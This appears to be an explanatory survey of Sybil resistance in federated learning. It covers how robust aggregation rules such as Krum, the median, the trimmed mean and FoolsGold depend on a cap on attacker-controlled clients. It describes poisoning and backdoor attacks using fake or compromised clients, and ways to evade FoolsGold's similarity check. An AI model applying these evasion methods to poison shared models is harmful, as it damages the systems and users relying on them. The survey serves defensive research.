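# How many clients can an attacker control? Sybil resistance, client identity and device attestation in federated learning

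## What does a robustness claim assume about the attacker's share of clients?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The participating phones, hospitals or banks are called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. By 2024, Google, Apple and Meta all ran federated learning systems in production, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), and Google had used its own to train word prediction and emoji suggestion in its Gboard keyboard.

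Keeping data with its owners protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from seeing how a client produced its update. A malicious client can therefore send anything. Robust aggregation rules combine updates in ways that limit the harm a minority of malicious clients can do. Many of these rules come with proofs, which assume a cap on how many clients are malicious.

### One training round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical training round in five steps, which can be illustrated with a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. First, the server selects clients from those that meet its conditions; a phone might check in only when it is plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected phones then download the current model and a small training program. Each phone runs the program on its stored text,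 which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on that text, and calculates how the parameters changed. The server collects and combines these changes, often dropping phones that are too slow. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model and starts the next round.

An update is therefore a long list of numbers, one for each parameter, and aggregation is how the server combines several such lists into one, usually by averaging them. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) found that federated averaging was still the most widely used method.

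The number of clients depends heavily on who they are. In cross-device systems they are phones and other consumer devices, from a few thousand to billions. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 picked by the server for each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part in training a model at most once. In cross-silo systems the clients are two to about a hundred organizations, and usually all of them take part in every round.

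The difference matters when bounding an attacker's share of clients. With 20 hospitals, one corrupt hospital is 5 percent of the clients, but the operator knows every participant by name and probably has a contract with each. In a phone system, the operator does not address phones individually and has limited control over which ones participate, because each phone checks its own battery, network and idle state to determine whether it can train.

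### Why an average can be steered by one client

Suppose ten clients each send a single number. Nine honest clients send 1. The tenth sends −59 to bring the average down to −5, since (9 − 59) / 10 = −5.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server computes any weighted sum of the updates with no weight equal to zero, one Byzantine client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, through fault or malice. For a plain average of n updates, the client multiplies its target by n and subtracts everyone else's updates. To hit the target exactly, it must know the other updates, which the proof allows. An attacker who doesn't know them is less precise but can still send numbers large enough to swamp the rest.

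Sending the −59 is an example of model poisoning, in which the attacker sends a manipulated update directly. To do that on a phone, the attacker has to break into the training software or replace it. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the local training data, for instance by mislabeling pictures, and lets the client software run as intended. This limits what the update can contain. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient is always 0 or 1, so unmodified software will never report 1,000 there, whatever the training data, but a model poisoner can. Data poisoning needs far less access to the device, though, so an attacker could plausibly do it on more clients.

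Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested plain averaging with very small shares of attackers and found that it held up much better than the theory had led people to expect. With model poisoning by 0.01 percent of clients, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 73.4 percent on a handwriting dataset and from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on a standard image dataset. With data poisoning by 0.1 percent of clients, the losses were two points or less. They read this as high robustness, which seems generous for the handwriting dataset, where one client in ten thousand caused a ten-point loss. The results also don't contradict the 2017 proof, which covers the worst update a client could send, while the simulations cover the attacks the team tried. In their tests, simply scaling down any update whose overall length exceeded a limit protected the model about as well as elaborate robust rules did, though they list the theoretical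 robustness of this method as "not established".

Even this reassuring result depends on a cap on the attacker's share of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already kept out Sybils, which are multiple client identities run by one adversary.

### What the robust rules tolerate

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, adopts a single client's update in each round and discards the rest. With n updates and an allowance for f Byzantine ones, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and adopts the one with the lowest score. Krum ignores more distant updates because two colluding clients could otherwise control the choice. One could send an update far from the others to shift the average, and the other could send exactly that average, which would have the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

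Krum's proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so with 50 updates, f can be at most 23. With these values, Krum scores each update by its distance to its 25 nearest neighbors. An attacker with 26 clients can send 26 identical updates, each of which then has 25 neighbors at distance zero and gets the best possible score.

The figure of 23 is also an upper limit that few real systems would reach. The theorem assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true of updates from phones with different owners. It also limits how noisy honest updates may be. With n = 50 and f = 23, the formula requires the true gradient (the direction that would reduce the error fastest) to be about 120 times as long as the typical distance between an honest update and that gradient. For f = 5 the factor is about 13. When f is close to its limit, honest clients must therefore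 send almost identical updates.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious and all send enormous numbers, the two middle values still come from honest clients. With 25, one of the two comes from the attacker. The rule therefore needs an honest majority, and no other rule removes that limit in general. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) cites an earlier proof that the problem is intractable once half the clients are Byzantine.

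The formal guarantee, however, requires more than an honest majority. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) requires the Byzantine fraction plus two further terms to stay below one half. One of those terms grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of clients, and it falls below one half only when the clients outnumber the parameters several times over. A keyboard model with millions of parameters and a few thousand phones per round falls far short of this condition. The median may still work well there, but this theorem does not show that it does.

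The trimmed mean falls between the median and the average. For each parameter, the server drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. This is safe only if k is at least the number of attackers. With 50 updates and 10 attackers, trimming 10 from each end leaves 30 values, all within the range that honest clients sent. If the operator trims only 5 from each end, 5 arbitrarily large values from the attacker can remain among the 40 averaged.

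### The number the operator types in

In Krum and the trimmed mean, the operator sets the assumed maximum number of attackers, f (or k), before training starts. Neither algorithm counts the attackers or stops more from joining. The median has no such setting, but it also assumes a maximum, fixed at just under half of the clients.

Experiments tend to hide this assumption because the people running them know how many clients are corrupted. Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 40 simulated machines and had two of them train on flipped labels, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. Accuracy with plain averaging dropped from 88.0 to 76.8 percent, while the trimmed mean reached 86.9 percent and the median 87.2. They set the trimmed mean to remove 5 percent of the values from each end, the same as the share of machines they had corrupted.

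Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the trimmed mean's setting is wrong. They split a ten-class image dataset among 16 clients, with either none or four of them Byzantine and sending random noise. The server used every setting from 0 to 7. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies in percent. "Uneven" means that clients held very different mixes of image classes. Random guessing would score 10.

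| Values trimmed from each end | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, even data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Trimming one value too few, three instead of four, lowers the model's accuracy from 75.8 percent to 25.7 percent in the easy case and almost to chance in the hard one. Random noise is also among the least sophisticated attacks, so the good results in the lower rows are weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense.

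Allowing for more attackers than are present also reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that the best achievable worst-case error is proportional to f̂ / (n − f − f̂), where n is the number of clients, f the true number of Byzantine clients and f̂ the number the operator allows for. With 16 clients and four attackers, raising f̂ from 4 to 7 increases this ratio from 0.5 to 1.4. When clients hold very different data, as phone users do, accuracy falls even with no attacker present, from 65.6 percent with no trimming to 43.4 percent with the maximum. An operator who wants a good product always has a reason to choose a low f̂, and will see no sign of trouble until the number of attackers exceeds it.

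Newer aggregation rules still assume a limit on the number of malicious clients, though they restrict the attacker in almost no other way. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes its adversary as the strongest possible, with full knowledge of the aggregation method and every honest update. It lets all malicious clients collude but limits them to fewer than half of the clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) gives the attacker the same knowledge and also fixes a maximum number of Byzantine clients in advance.

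### The premise in full

All these guarantees assume that no single adversary controls more than a stated share of a named population of clients over a named period. That share must be somewhat below the guarantee's limit, because f counts every Byzantine client, including broken phones and clients controlled by other attackers.

An attacker fraction is ambiguous unless the population is named, because a federated learning system has at least three. Enrolled clients are all those the operator has admitted. Available clients are those offering to train at a given time. The cohort is the group the server selects for one round. An attacker with 2,000 devices holds 0.02 percent of ten million enrolled clients, but 1 percent of the 200,000 available one night.

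Krum, the median and the trimmed mean process only the cohort's updates, so their limits apply to the attacker's share of the cohort. Evidence about attackers nearly always concerns the enrolled population, where an operator can count accounts and credentials. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, show that this difference is dangerous because random selection can put a Byzantine majority into a small cohort even when most clients in the population are honest. To calculate the cohort share, they start from a known upper bound on the Byzantine share of all clients, which they call a standard assumption.

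The period also matters because the proof in Allouah and colleagues requires the number of Byzantine clients to stay within the limit in every round, and training a cross-device model may take thousands of rounds. A share measured at enrollment can be out of date a week later if an attacker keeps adding fake clients or taking over real ones.

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each claim. In an assurance case for a federated model, a claim such as "at most 23 of the 50 clients in any cohort are Byzantine" needs evidence about who can obtain client identities, how many they can obtain and at what cost. This evidence must come from outside the algorithm, because the aggregation rule takes the number as given and would run the same way if it were false.

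## How does one attacker become many clients?

A server can count the identities enrolled with it, such as accounts or cryptographic keys, but cannot determine which belong to the same attacker. An attacker can control more clients by registering extra identities or taking over other people's clients.

### Why identities cannot prove that they are distinct

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the first method its name. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers owned by strangers cooperate with nobody in charge. Such a system might store a file on three strangers' machines so that no single owner can destroy it. If the three are one machine under three names, its owner can destroy every copy. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can always pose as several participants, except under assumptions that no large system can meet.

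His model favors the defenders. Every message arrives, and public-key cryptography works, so nobody can forge another participant's identity. Cryptography can show that the same key signed two messages, but not that two keys have different owners, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. Without an authority, a participant must either test newcomers itself or rely on others who have tested them.

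A direct test has to be a task that one computer can't do for two identities at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Suppose the weakest phone that the system wants to admit can solve one puzzle in a minute. An attacker with 500 times that computing power can solve 500 puzzles in the same minute and get 500 identities. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because it shuts out the weakest honest phones before it reduces the attacker's advantage over them.

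Timing matters even more, because if the tests take place one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and claim any number of identities. Douceur noted a partial exception, in which a tester asks each identity to store a large block of unique data and keeps demanding random pieces of it. This would eventually expose an attacker who had deleted one block to make room for the next, but it works only if the blocks fill most of each honest device's storage.

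Relying on accepted members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, q colluding members can admit unlimited fakes. Even one weak attacker can exploit honest members who run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten in turn and get 100 identities accepted.

According to Douceur, if each faulty participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants. With φ at one half and ten identities per faulty participant, that is one participant in 20. The exact limit is higher, at one in 11, because the extra identities also enlarge the total. With ten honest participants holding one identity each and one attacker holding ten, half of all identities are faulty.

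To prevent this, every participant would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to validate all identities simultaneously, and each new identity would need more vouchers than there are faulty participants in the system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

Coordinating training does not reveal to a federated learning server who owns each client. If the server accepts any device that runs the right app, it is in the position of Douceur's lone participant facing strangers. The server makes its own decisions about clients, so Douceur's argument about vouching does not apply, but the argument about direct tests applies in full. Phones differ enormously from the computers an attacker can rent, and phones that check in only when idle and plugged in will never all be present for a simultaneous test.

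Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's examples include a storage network that derived identities from internet addresses, which a central body allocates, and a platform that tied machines to keys in their hardware, which made the hardware's supplier the authority. He warned that changes made elsewhere can break such schemes unnoticed. For instance, a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have undone much of the central allocation that the storage network depended on.

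### Adding clients and converting them

An attacker can add fake clients, which increases the total number of clients, or compromise honest ones, which leaves the total unchanged but reduces the number of honest clients. So the attacker's share of the population is calculated differently in each case.

Suppose a system has H honest clients and the attacker adds m fakes. The total is then H + m, and the attacker's share is f = m / (H + m). Multiplying out gives fH + fm = m, so fH = m(1 − f), and therefore

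m = fH / (1 − f).

With compromise, the total stays at H, and the attacker needs only fH clients. For H = 1,000, rounding up to whole clients:

| Attacker's share | Fake clients to add | Genuine clients to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112 | 100 |
| 20% | 250 | 200 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 |

Each additional fake client adds less to the attacker's share as that share grows. Going from 50 to 80 percent would take 3,000 more fake clients, compared with 300 more compromised ones. An attacker who already controls c of the original H clients needs (fH − c) / (1 − f) fakes to reach share f. For example, an attacker who controls one of 1,000 original clients needs 249 fakes to reach 20 percent.

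H must refer to the population in which the share matters. In the earlier example of ten million enrolled phones with 200,000 available one night, suppose that 198,000 honest phones are available. An attacker then needs 22,000 fakes to make up 10 percent of the available clients, although that is only about 0.2 percent of enrollment. Fakes also suit this purpose better than compromised phones, because most real phones are unplugged or in use at any given time, while an attacker can have every fake report that it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.

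An operator watching enrollment might notice thousands of new clients. Compromise leaves the client count unchanged, so no such signal appears.

An attacker can also gain influence without controlling more clients. Federated averaging usually weights each update by the number of training examples the client reports. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) points out that a client can therefore dominate the average by claiming a large dataset. A client that claims 100 times the usual number of examples counts as much as 100 ordinary clients, so limiting identities protects plain averaging only if the server also limits each client's weight.

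### What a group of Sybils can do

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) classifies Sybils by the data behind their updates, how closely they coordinate, and whether they stay in training.

Clones all train on the same dataset, for example images of the digit 1 labeled as 7. Act-alikes train on different datasets. Clowns don't train at all and send synthetic updates. Because clones and act-alikes do train, they can run the official client software and attack by poisoning their data, while clowns have to tamper with the software or replace it.

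Uncoordinated Sybils rely on numbers alone. Sybils in a swarm share information occasionally, and puppets synchronize in every round. Puppets can divide a task, like the two colluding clients that Krum is designed to handle.

Sybils that stay in the system for a long time, called remainers, can build a good reputation with the server. Churners leave and rejoin so that the server can't connect their new activity with the old. When Fung and colleagues wrote, neither attacks nor defenses in federated learning accounted for churn, but it matters for any defense that keeps a history for each client.

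Adding Sybils gives an attacker more influence but no more information, because each one receives the same global model from the server and none sees an honest client's data or update. A compromised phone, by contrast, gives the attacker access to its owner's data.

### Keeping the training from finishing

Sybils can also waste honest clients' battery and bandwidth by prolonging training. Many training jobs have no fixed length, and the server stops them when updates become small or when the error on held-out data stops improving. Sybils can send updates that keep the stopping condition from being met. Fung and colleagues call this a training inflation attack.

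The attack was tested with five Sybils and ten honest clients training a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits. Training went on indefinitely. An operator would probably notice that, so the experiments also included less obvious versions, in which the attacker chose when training finished by having the Sybils either send tiny updates or gradually reduce their learning rate.

The same attack worked against Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, when the operator had set f, the number of attackers to expect, to 2. Fung and colleagues describe Multi-Krum as discarding the f most isolated updates and averaging the rest, so at least three of the five Sybils' updates remained in every average. The attack failed when f exceeded the number of Sybils. Krum requires the number of clients to be greater than 2f + 2, so with 15 clients the operator could have set f as high as 6.

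This was a tiny system with a very simple model. Fung and colleagues also assume that the operator does not verify accounts or devices, or that the attacker can get past verification. Training for a fixed number of rounds removes this weakness at any scale, but Sybils can still damage the model.

### Fakes that have no data

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that production systems were already fairly robust because compromising more than a tiny share of phones costs too much. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agreed that compromising phones is expensive, since an attacker has to defeat anti-malware software or buy access to devices that someone else has already infected. But they replied that an attacker can create fake phones instead, by running several copies of a phone emulator on one computer, with full control over each. They infer the low cost of this approach from the availability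 of free emulators and did not enroll fake phones in a real system.

Cao and Gong's attack needs only the global model that every selected client receives. The attacker picks a useless model, such as one with random parameters, and in each round the fake clients send greatly enlarged updates that pull the global model toward it. Because the target stays fixed, these updates mostly add up over the rounds. Cao and Gong suspect that simpler attacks, such as sending random noise, do less damage because their updates point in different directions and cancel out.

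With 1,000 genuine clients, ten fakes were enough to reduce a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. The trimmed mean withstood more fakes. On a dataset of shopping records, 100 fakes lowered its accuracy by 32 percent and 250 lowered it by 49 percent, while the simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4 percent with 100 fakes. The server in these tests knew exactly how many fakes were present and trimmed accordingly. On a dataset of clothing images, the highest accuracy under attack was still only 68 percent when the server combined the trimmed mean with a cap on the length of updates, compared with 85 percent without an attack.

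Cao and Gong's "10 percent" is the ratio of the 100 fakes to the genuine clients. The fakes make up 9.1 percent of all clients. If the ratio of fakes to genuine clients is r, the fakes' share of all clients is r / (1 + r), so the paper's "25 percent" is a 20 percent share.

### One real client and 249 fakes

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) observe that research had split between assuming that an attacker compromises under 1 percent of real clients and assuming that it adds more than 10 percent fake clients. They consider adding fake clients en masse unrealistic for applications like Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri, which have protections against it, but plausible for systems built on less secure third-party software or on social networks with many fake accounts.

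In a proposed hybrid attack, the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to train an image generator. The attacker uses the synthetic images to estimate what honest updates look like, so its fake clients can send harmful updates that the aggregation rule will accept.

The main experiments divided CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images in ten classes, among 1,000 clients. The server selected 25 clients at random in each of 2,000 rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent when the attacker controlled 20 percent of all clients. Random guessing would score 10 percent.

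| Aggregation rule | No attack | 251 fakes | 1 compromised, 249 fakes | 200 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.05 | 32.78 | 13.29 | 10.61 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.66 | 32.49 | 20.61 | 10.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.44 | 79.89 | 24.71 | 23.07 |
| Cap on update length | 78.86 | 27.55 | 22.05 | 10.00 |
| Assumed cost of attack | | $251 | $250 | $20,000 |

Under median aggregation, one compromised client plus fakes did nearly as much damage as 200 compromised clients. Compromising three or five clients lowered accuracy only a little further, to 11.71 and 11.49 percent. The pattern was the same when the attacker controlled a smaller share of clients. At 5 percent, accuracy was 63.94 percent with fakes alone, 49.08 percent with one compromised client plus fakes, and 48.01 percent with compromised clients alone.

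These figures make the defenses look stronger than they are, because Mozaffari and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, taking the median of five runs. They also gave the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious clients in each round.

The median failed even though honest clients were in the majority in nearly every round. With a 20 percent share, an average cohort of 25 contains five malicious clients, and they would hold a majority of 13 less than once in 2,500 rounds. But the median only guarantees that each parameter stays within the range of honest values. If five attackers all send high values, the median of the 25 is the 13th lowest of the 20 honest values, while the honest median lies between the 10th and 11th. Clients with different data send widely spread values, so a shift of a few ranks can be a large change in value,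 and the attacker repeats it for thousands of parameters in every round.

A cap on update length fails for another reason. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, but malicious ones can remain at the maximum length. In the test with 112 fake clients, the malicious updates were longer than the honest ones after about 1,500 rounds and had more influence on the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found a cap adequate, but they tested far smaller shares of attackers.

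Multi-Krum easily discarded updates from fake clients with no data, because those updates looked nothing like honest ones. The hybrid attack got past it, but needed the generator to do so effectively. In a test with five compromised clients and 106 fakes, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by 6.5 points when the fakes used copies of the compromised clients' images, and by 47.8 points when they used generated images. The attack still worked with only one compromised client, even though the attacker then had no examples of three of the ten classes.

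However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a real client. The attackers with only fake clients used Cao and Gong's method, which doesn't use the server's aggregation rule. The hybrid and compromised-client attackers used a stronger method tuned to that rule. Some of the drop from 32.78 to 13.29 percent must come from this difference.

The damage was also much smaller on a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,400 writers. With 20 percent malicious clients, accuracy with median aggregation fell from 84.29 percent to 78.48 percent with fake clients, 73.61 percent with four compromised clients plus fakes, and 69.93 percent with 680 compromised clients.

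For their dollar figures, Mozaffari and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy control of an infected device, or bot, for $1 and that 1 percent of bots run the target application. To obtain 200 compromised clients, the attacker must therefore buy 20,000 bots and discard 19,800. Fake clients don't need the application already installed, so 251 of them cost $251. The hybrid attacker buys 250 bots, expects to find at least one with the application and its data, and turns the others into fakes.

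The 80-fold difference in cost between compromised and fake clients follows from the assumption that 1 percent of bots run the application. If 10 percent ran it, the difference would be eightfold. The low cost of the hybrid attack depends on the same figure. Even at 1 percent, a batch of 250 bots has about an 8 percent chance of containing no real client. If only one bot in 10,000 ran the application, the attacker would have to buy about 10,000 bots to find one, and the hybrid attack would cost around $10,000.

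The model also leaves out the cost of enrolling clients. If a server requires a verified account or a hardware-backed credential, each fake client costs the attacker more, possibly much more.

### What has changed since

A better attack overcame Multi-Krum's resistance to fake clients without data. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that much of the damage from Cao and Gong's attack still cancels out, because more than a third of the malicious update's parameters change direction between rounds. In their own attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker picks a random direction at the start and pushes the global model that way throughout. The attacker checks whether the model is moving as intended and sends smaller updates if the server seems to be filtering them out.

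They tested it with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fakes that had no real data and no knowledge of the defense. They report this as 20 percent fakes, measured against the genuine clients, which is 16.7 percent of all clients. Across five datasets, each tested with eight defenses and with plain averaging, the error rate rose by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model did about as well as random guessing. On CIFAR-10, 60 fakes (4.8 percent of all clients) broke every defense except two filtering methods, Multi-Krum and FLAME, and 240 fakes broke those as well. At least in simulation, then, fake clients no longer need help from a compromised genuine client to be dangerous.

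*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier Sybil attacks because they often depended on sharing real clients' data, and gives the Sybils synthetic data instead. Like the hybrid attack, this weakens the idea that fake clients are easy to spot because they have no data to train on.

*XFED* (2026) acknowledges that emulators make it cheap to create many fake clients, but argues that client verification is more likely to catch these than it is to catch compromised phones. Compromised phones are hard to coordinate because they join and leave unpredictably, so the paper proposes an attack in which the malicious clients don't coordinate at all. They still count toward a single attacker's share because one adversary chose what they all do, but a defense that looks for signs of coordination may find none.

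*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with an attacker who controls several clients at once and knows the server's aggregation rule. It describes current defenses as designed for a single attacker who doesn't collude, which seems inconsistent with Krum and ProDiGy, since both account for collusion. Its experiments, too, ran only on a simulated system.

The distinction between fake and compromised clients remains standard. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a voting-based defense, lists both as ways for an attacker to get in. It focuses on backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so an operator may not notice it.

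Tertulino and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of Douceur's argument. They split real patient records among ten simulated hospitals to train a model that predicts deaths in hospital. A system this small is easy to overrun if anyone can join. By the formula above, an attacker needs ten fake clients to control half of the total and 15 to control 60 percent. The median, trimmed mean and Krum rules all withstood a minority of Sybils, but all three failed when half of the participants were Sybils trained on real records with reversed labels.

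They then required each hospital to hold a credential from a recognized authority, such as a licensing board. The system rejected every update from a participant without one, and the model performed as well as it had without an attack, even when 60 percent of the would-be participants were Sybils. This protection depends on the authority being honest and keeping its signing key safe, the kind of central trust that Douceur said no large system could do without. The credential check also did not stop hospitals with valid credentials from reversing their own labels. The credential check and the median together withstood both attacks.

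## Can the server recognize Sybils from their updates?

A server that cannot verify its clients' identities can still examine the updates they send. Suppose an attacker runs several Sybils to make a digit classifier read every 1 as a 7. The Sybils all have to push the model in roughly the same direction, while honest clients push it in different directions because they hold different data. The server could look for clients whose updates are unusually alike and reduce their influence, without guessing how many Sybils there are.

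Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that two Sybils can be enough to poison a model under plain averaging. They gave each of ten honest clients all the training images of a different digit, so that only one had any 1s, and then added Sybils holding 1s labeled as 7s. One Sybil made the model classify 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s. Two raised that to 96.2 percent, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 percent. Two were enough because they only had to outnumber the one client that held correctly labeled 1s.

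The FoolsGold defense multiplies each client's update by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls as the client's updates become more similar to another client's.

### How FoolsGold sets the weights

The server keeps an update history for each client, the running total of the updates that client has sent. In a single round, a client trains on a small random batch of its data, so even two Sybils with the same goal can send quite different updates. Over many rounds the randomness averages out, and each total points toward whatever the client is training for.

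The server then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of totals. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Fung and colleagues preferred it to distance because Sybils can easily vary the lengths of their updates, while an update's direction shows what it is for.

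This comparison should cover only indicative features, the parameters that matter to the model's predictions or to the attack. Otherwise, Sybils could look different from one another by changing parameters that have no effect. The server judges importance by the size of the parameters in the model's last layer, and either ignores the small ones or gives them less weight.

In this example, two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.10 to the only honest client. The table shows all three clients at each remaining step.

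| Step | Sybil 1 | Sybil 2 | Honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to any other client | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| The same after pardoning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| One minus that similarity | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Rescaled so that the top score is 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Final weight after the logit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil. If client A's highest similarity is lower than client B's, the server multiplies A's similarity to B by A's highest similarity divided by B's. Here the honest client's similarity to the Sybils falls from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.01, which doesn't affect the outcome. Pardoning would change the outcome for a second honest client with a similarity of 0.70 to the Sybils and 0.10 to the other honest client. It would lower the 0.70 to 0.50 and give that client a final weight of about 0.53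 instead of 0.

Rescaling divides every score by the highest one, so at least one client always keeps its full weight. This assumes that at least one client is honest. It also means a system with only honest clients should lose little.

The last step applies the logit function, ln(a / (1 − a)), to each rescaled score a, adds 0.5 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. At the default setting, scores below about 0.38 become 0 and scores above about 0.62 become 1. The step is necessary because small weights add up. At a weight of 0.02 each, 990 Sybils would count as much as 19.8 clients with full weight, enough to outweigh ten honest ones.

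### How it performed

In 2020, Fung and colleagues compared FoolsGold with several robust aggregation rules, using the same setup of ten honest clients with one digit each. They added up to nine Sybils and tested both mislabeled 1s and a backdoor that made the model read any image with a white pixel in the corner as a 7. FoolsGold withstood all nine Sybils. Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all failed as the number of Sybils grew, even though Multi-Krum was configured with the exact number.

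Although the nine Sybils were a minority of the 19 clients, the honest majority did not protect the 1s because only one honest client had any. Multi-Krum did especially badly because the honest clients' updates differed widely while the Sybils' were close together, so it discarded honest updates as outliers.

FoolsGold also blocked an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest clients, but the attack succeeded without the logit step. FoolsGold detects a large group of Sybils more easily than a small one, because each Sybil has more near-copies.

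The one-digit setup favors FoolsGold because clients with no classes in common send very different updates. The team therefore varied the overlap in clients' data, separately for honest clients and Sybils, from one class per client to an even mix of all classes. In all 25 combinations, for both digits and photographs of faces, attacks by five Sybils against ten honest clients succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of the targeted images. Honest clients with the same mix of classes still sent distinguishable updates because they trained on different random batches.

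FoolsGold wrongly penalized an honest client on KDDCup, a network traffic dataset with 23 classes, some with as few as five examples. When a single attacker joined, FoolsGold flagged the honest client as colluding with the attacker and reduced that client's weight, so the model did worse on the client's data. Pardoning limits such errors but doesn't eliminate them. In a separate KDDCup test with five Sybils, FoolsGold stopped the attack with or without pardoning, but overall error was higher without it.

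These systems were small, with 10 to 50 honest clients. For most of the tests, the team switched off two parts of the design, the update history and the filter for indicative features. FoolsGold could therefore stop simple attacks using only a single round's updates. It needed the history when updates were noisier. When clients trained on one example at a time and Sybils mixed in some correct data, the attack succeeded without the history.

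FoolsGold adds up each client's past updates, but in phone systems most phones take part in training a model at most once, so the server has no history to use. It also has none for Sybils that churn, replacing old identities with new ones, and Fung and colleagues list FoolsGold as a defense only against Sybils that stay.

### How an attacker can get around it

FoolsGold cannot detect an attacker with one client, because that client has no other Sybil to resemble. It also doesn't limit the length of updates, so a lone attacker can send one large enough to replace the model. Fung and colleagues therefore added Multi-Krum, set to tolerate one attacker. The combination stopped five Sybils and a lone attacker operating at the same time, which neither defense could do by itself.

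In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that combining FoolsGold with Krum adds nothing, because a single malicious client can get past Krum. Their attacker starts with the update it wants to send and moves it toward the average honest update until Krum selects it. With one malicious client out of 20, the resulting backdoor worked 97 percent of the time. They did not test the combination, however. Their attacker also sees every honest update before sending its own, which a real attacker normally could not do.

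Sybils can also disguise their similarity by working in pairs. One adds a random vector to its poisoned update, and the other subtracts the same vector. Suppose both want to send (1, 0), where the first number poisons the model and the second changes a parameter that hardly matters. If they send (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the total is still (2, 0), but their cosine similarity drops from 1 to −0.8. In 2018 the team had argued that a Sybil can't change the direction of its update without weakening the attack, which is true for one client but not for two whose changes cancel out.

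This attack succeeded on the digit classifier when the server compared all features. When it compared only the most important 10 percent or fewer, the added vectors no longer affected the comparison, and the attack almost never worked. But at 1 percent, honest clients also began to look alike, and accuracy fell. Digit images are an easy case for this filter because much of each image is black background, which makes many parameters irrelevant. For deep networks, FoolsGold compares only the last layer, because the team had no good way to judge which of the other parameters matter.

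A more patient attacker can measure how similar its Sybils appear and send poisoned updates only while that similarity is below a threshold. In a test with two Sybils on the digit task, FoolsGold caught them at any threshold above 0.27. Below that, they could escape detection, but they poisoned less often and so had less influence. The attacker can make up for this with more Sybils. If each poisons a quarter of the time, the attacker needs four to match each honest client that has correct data for the targeted class.

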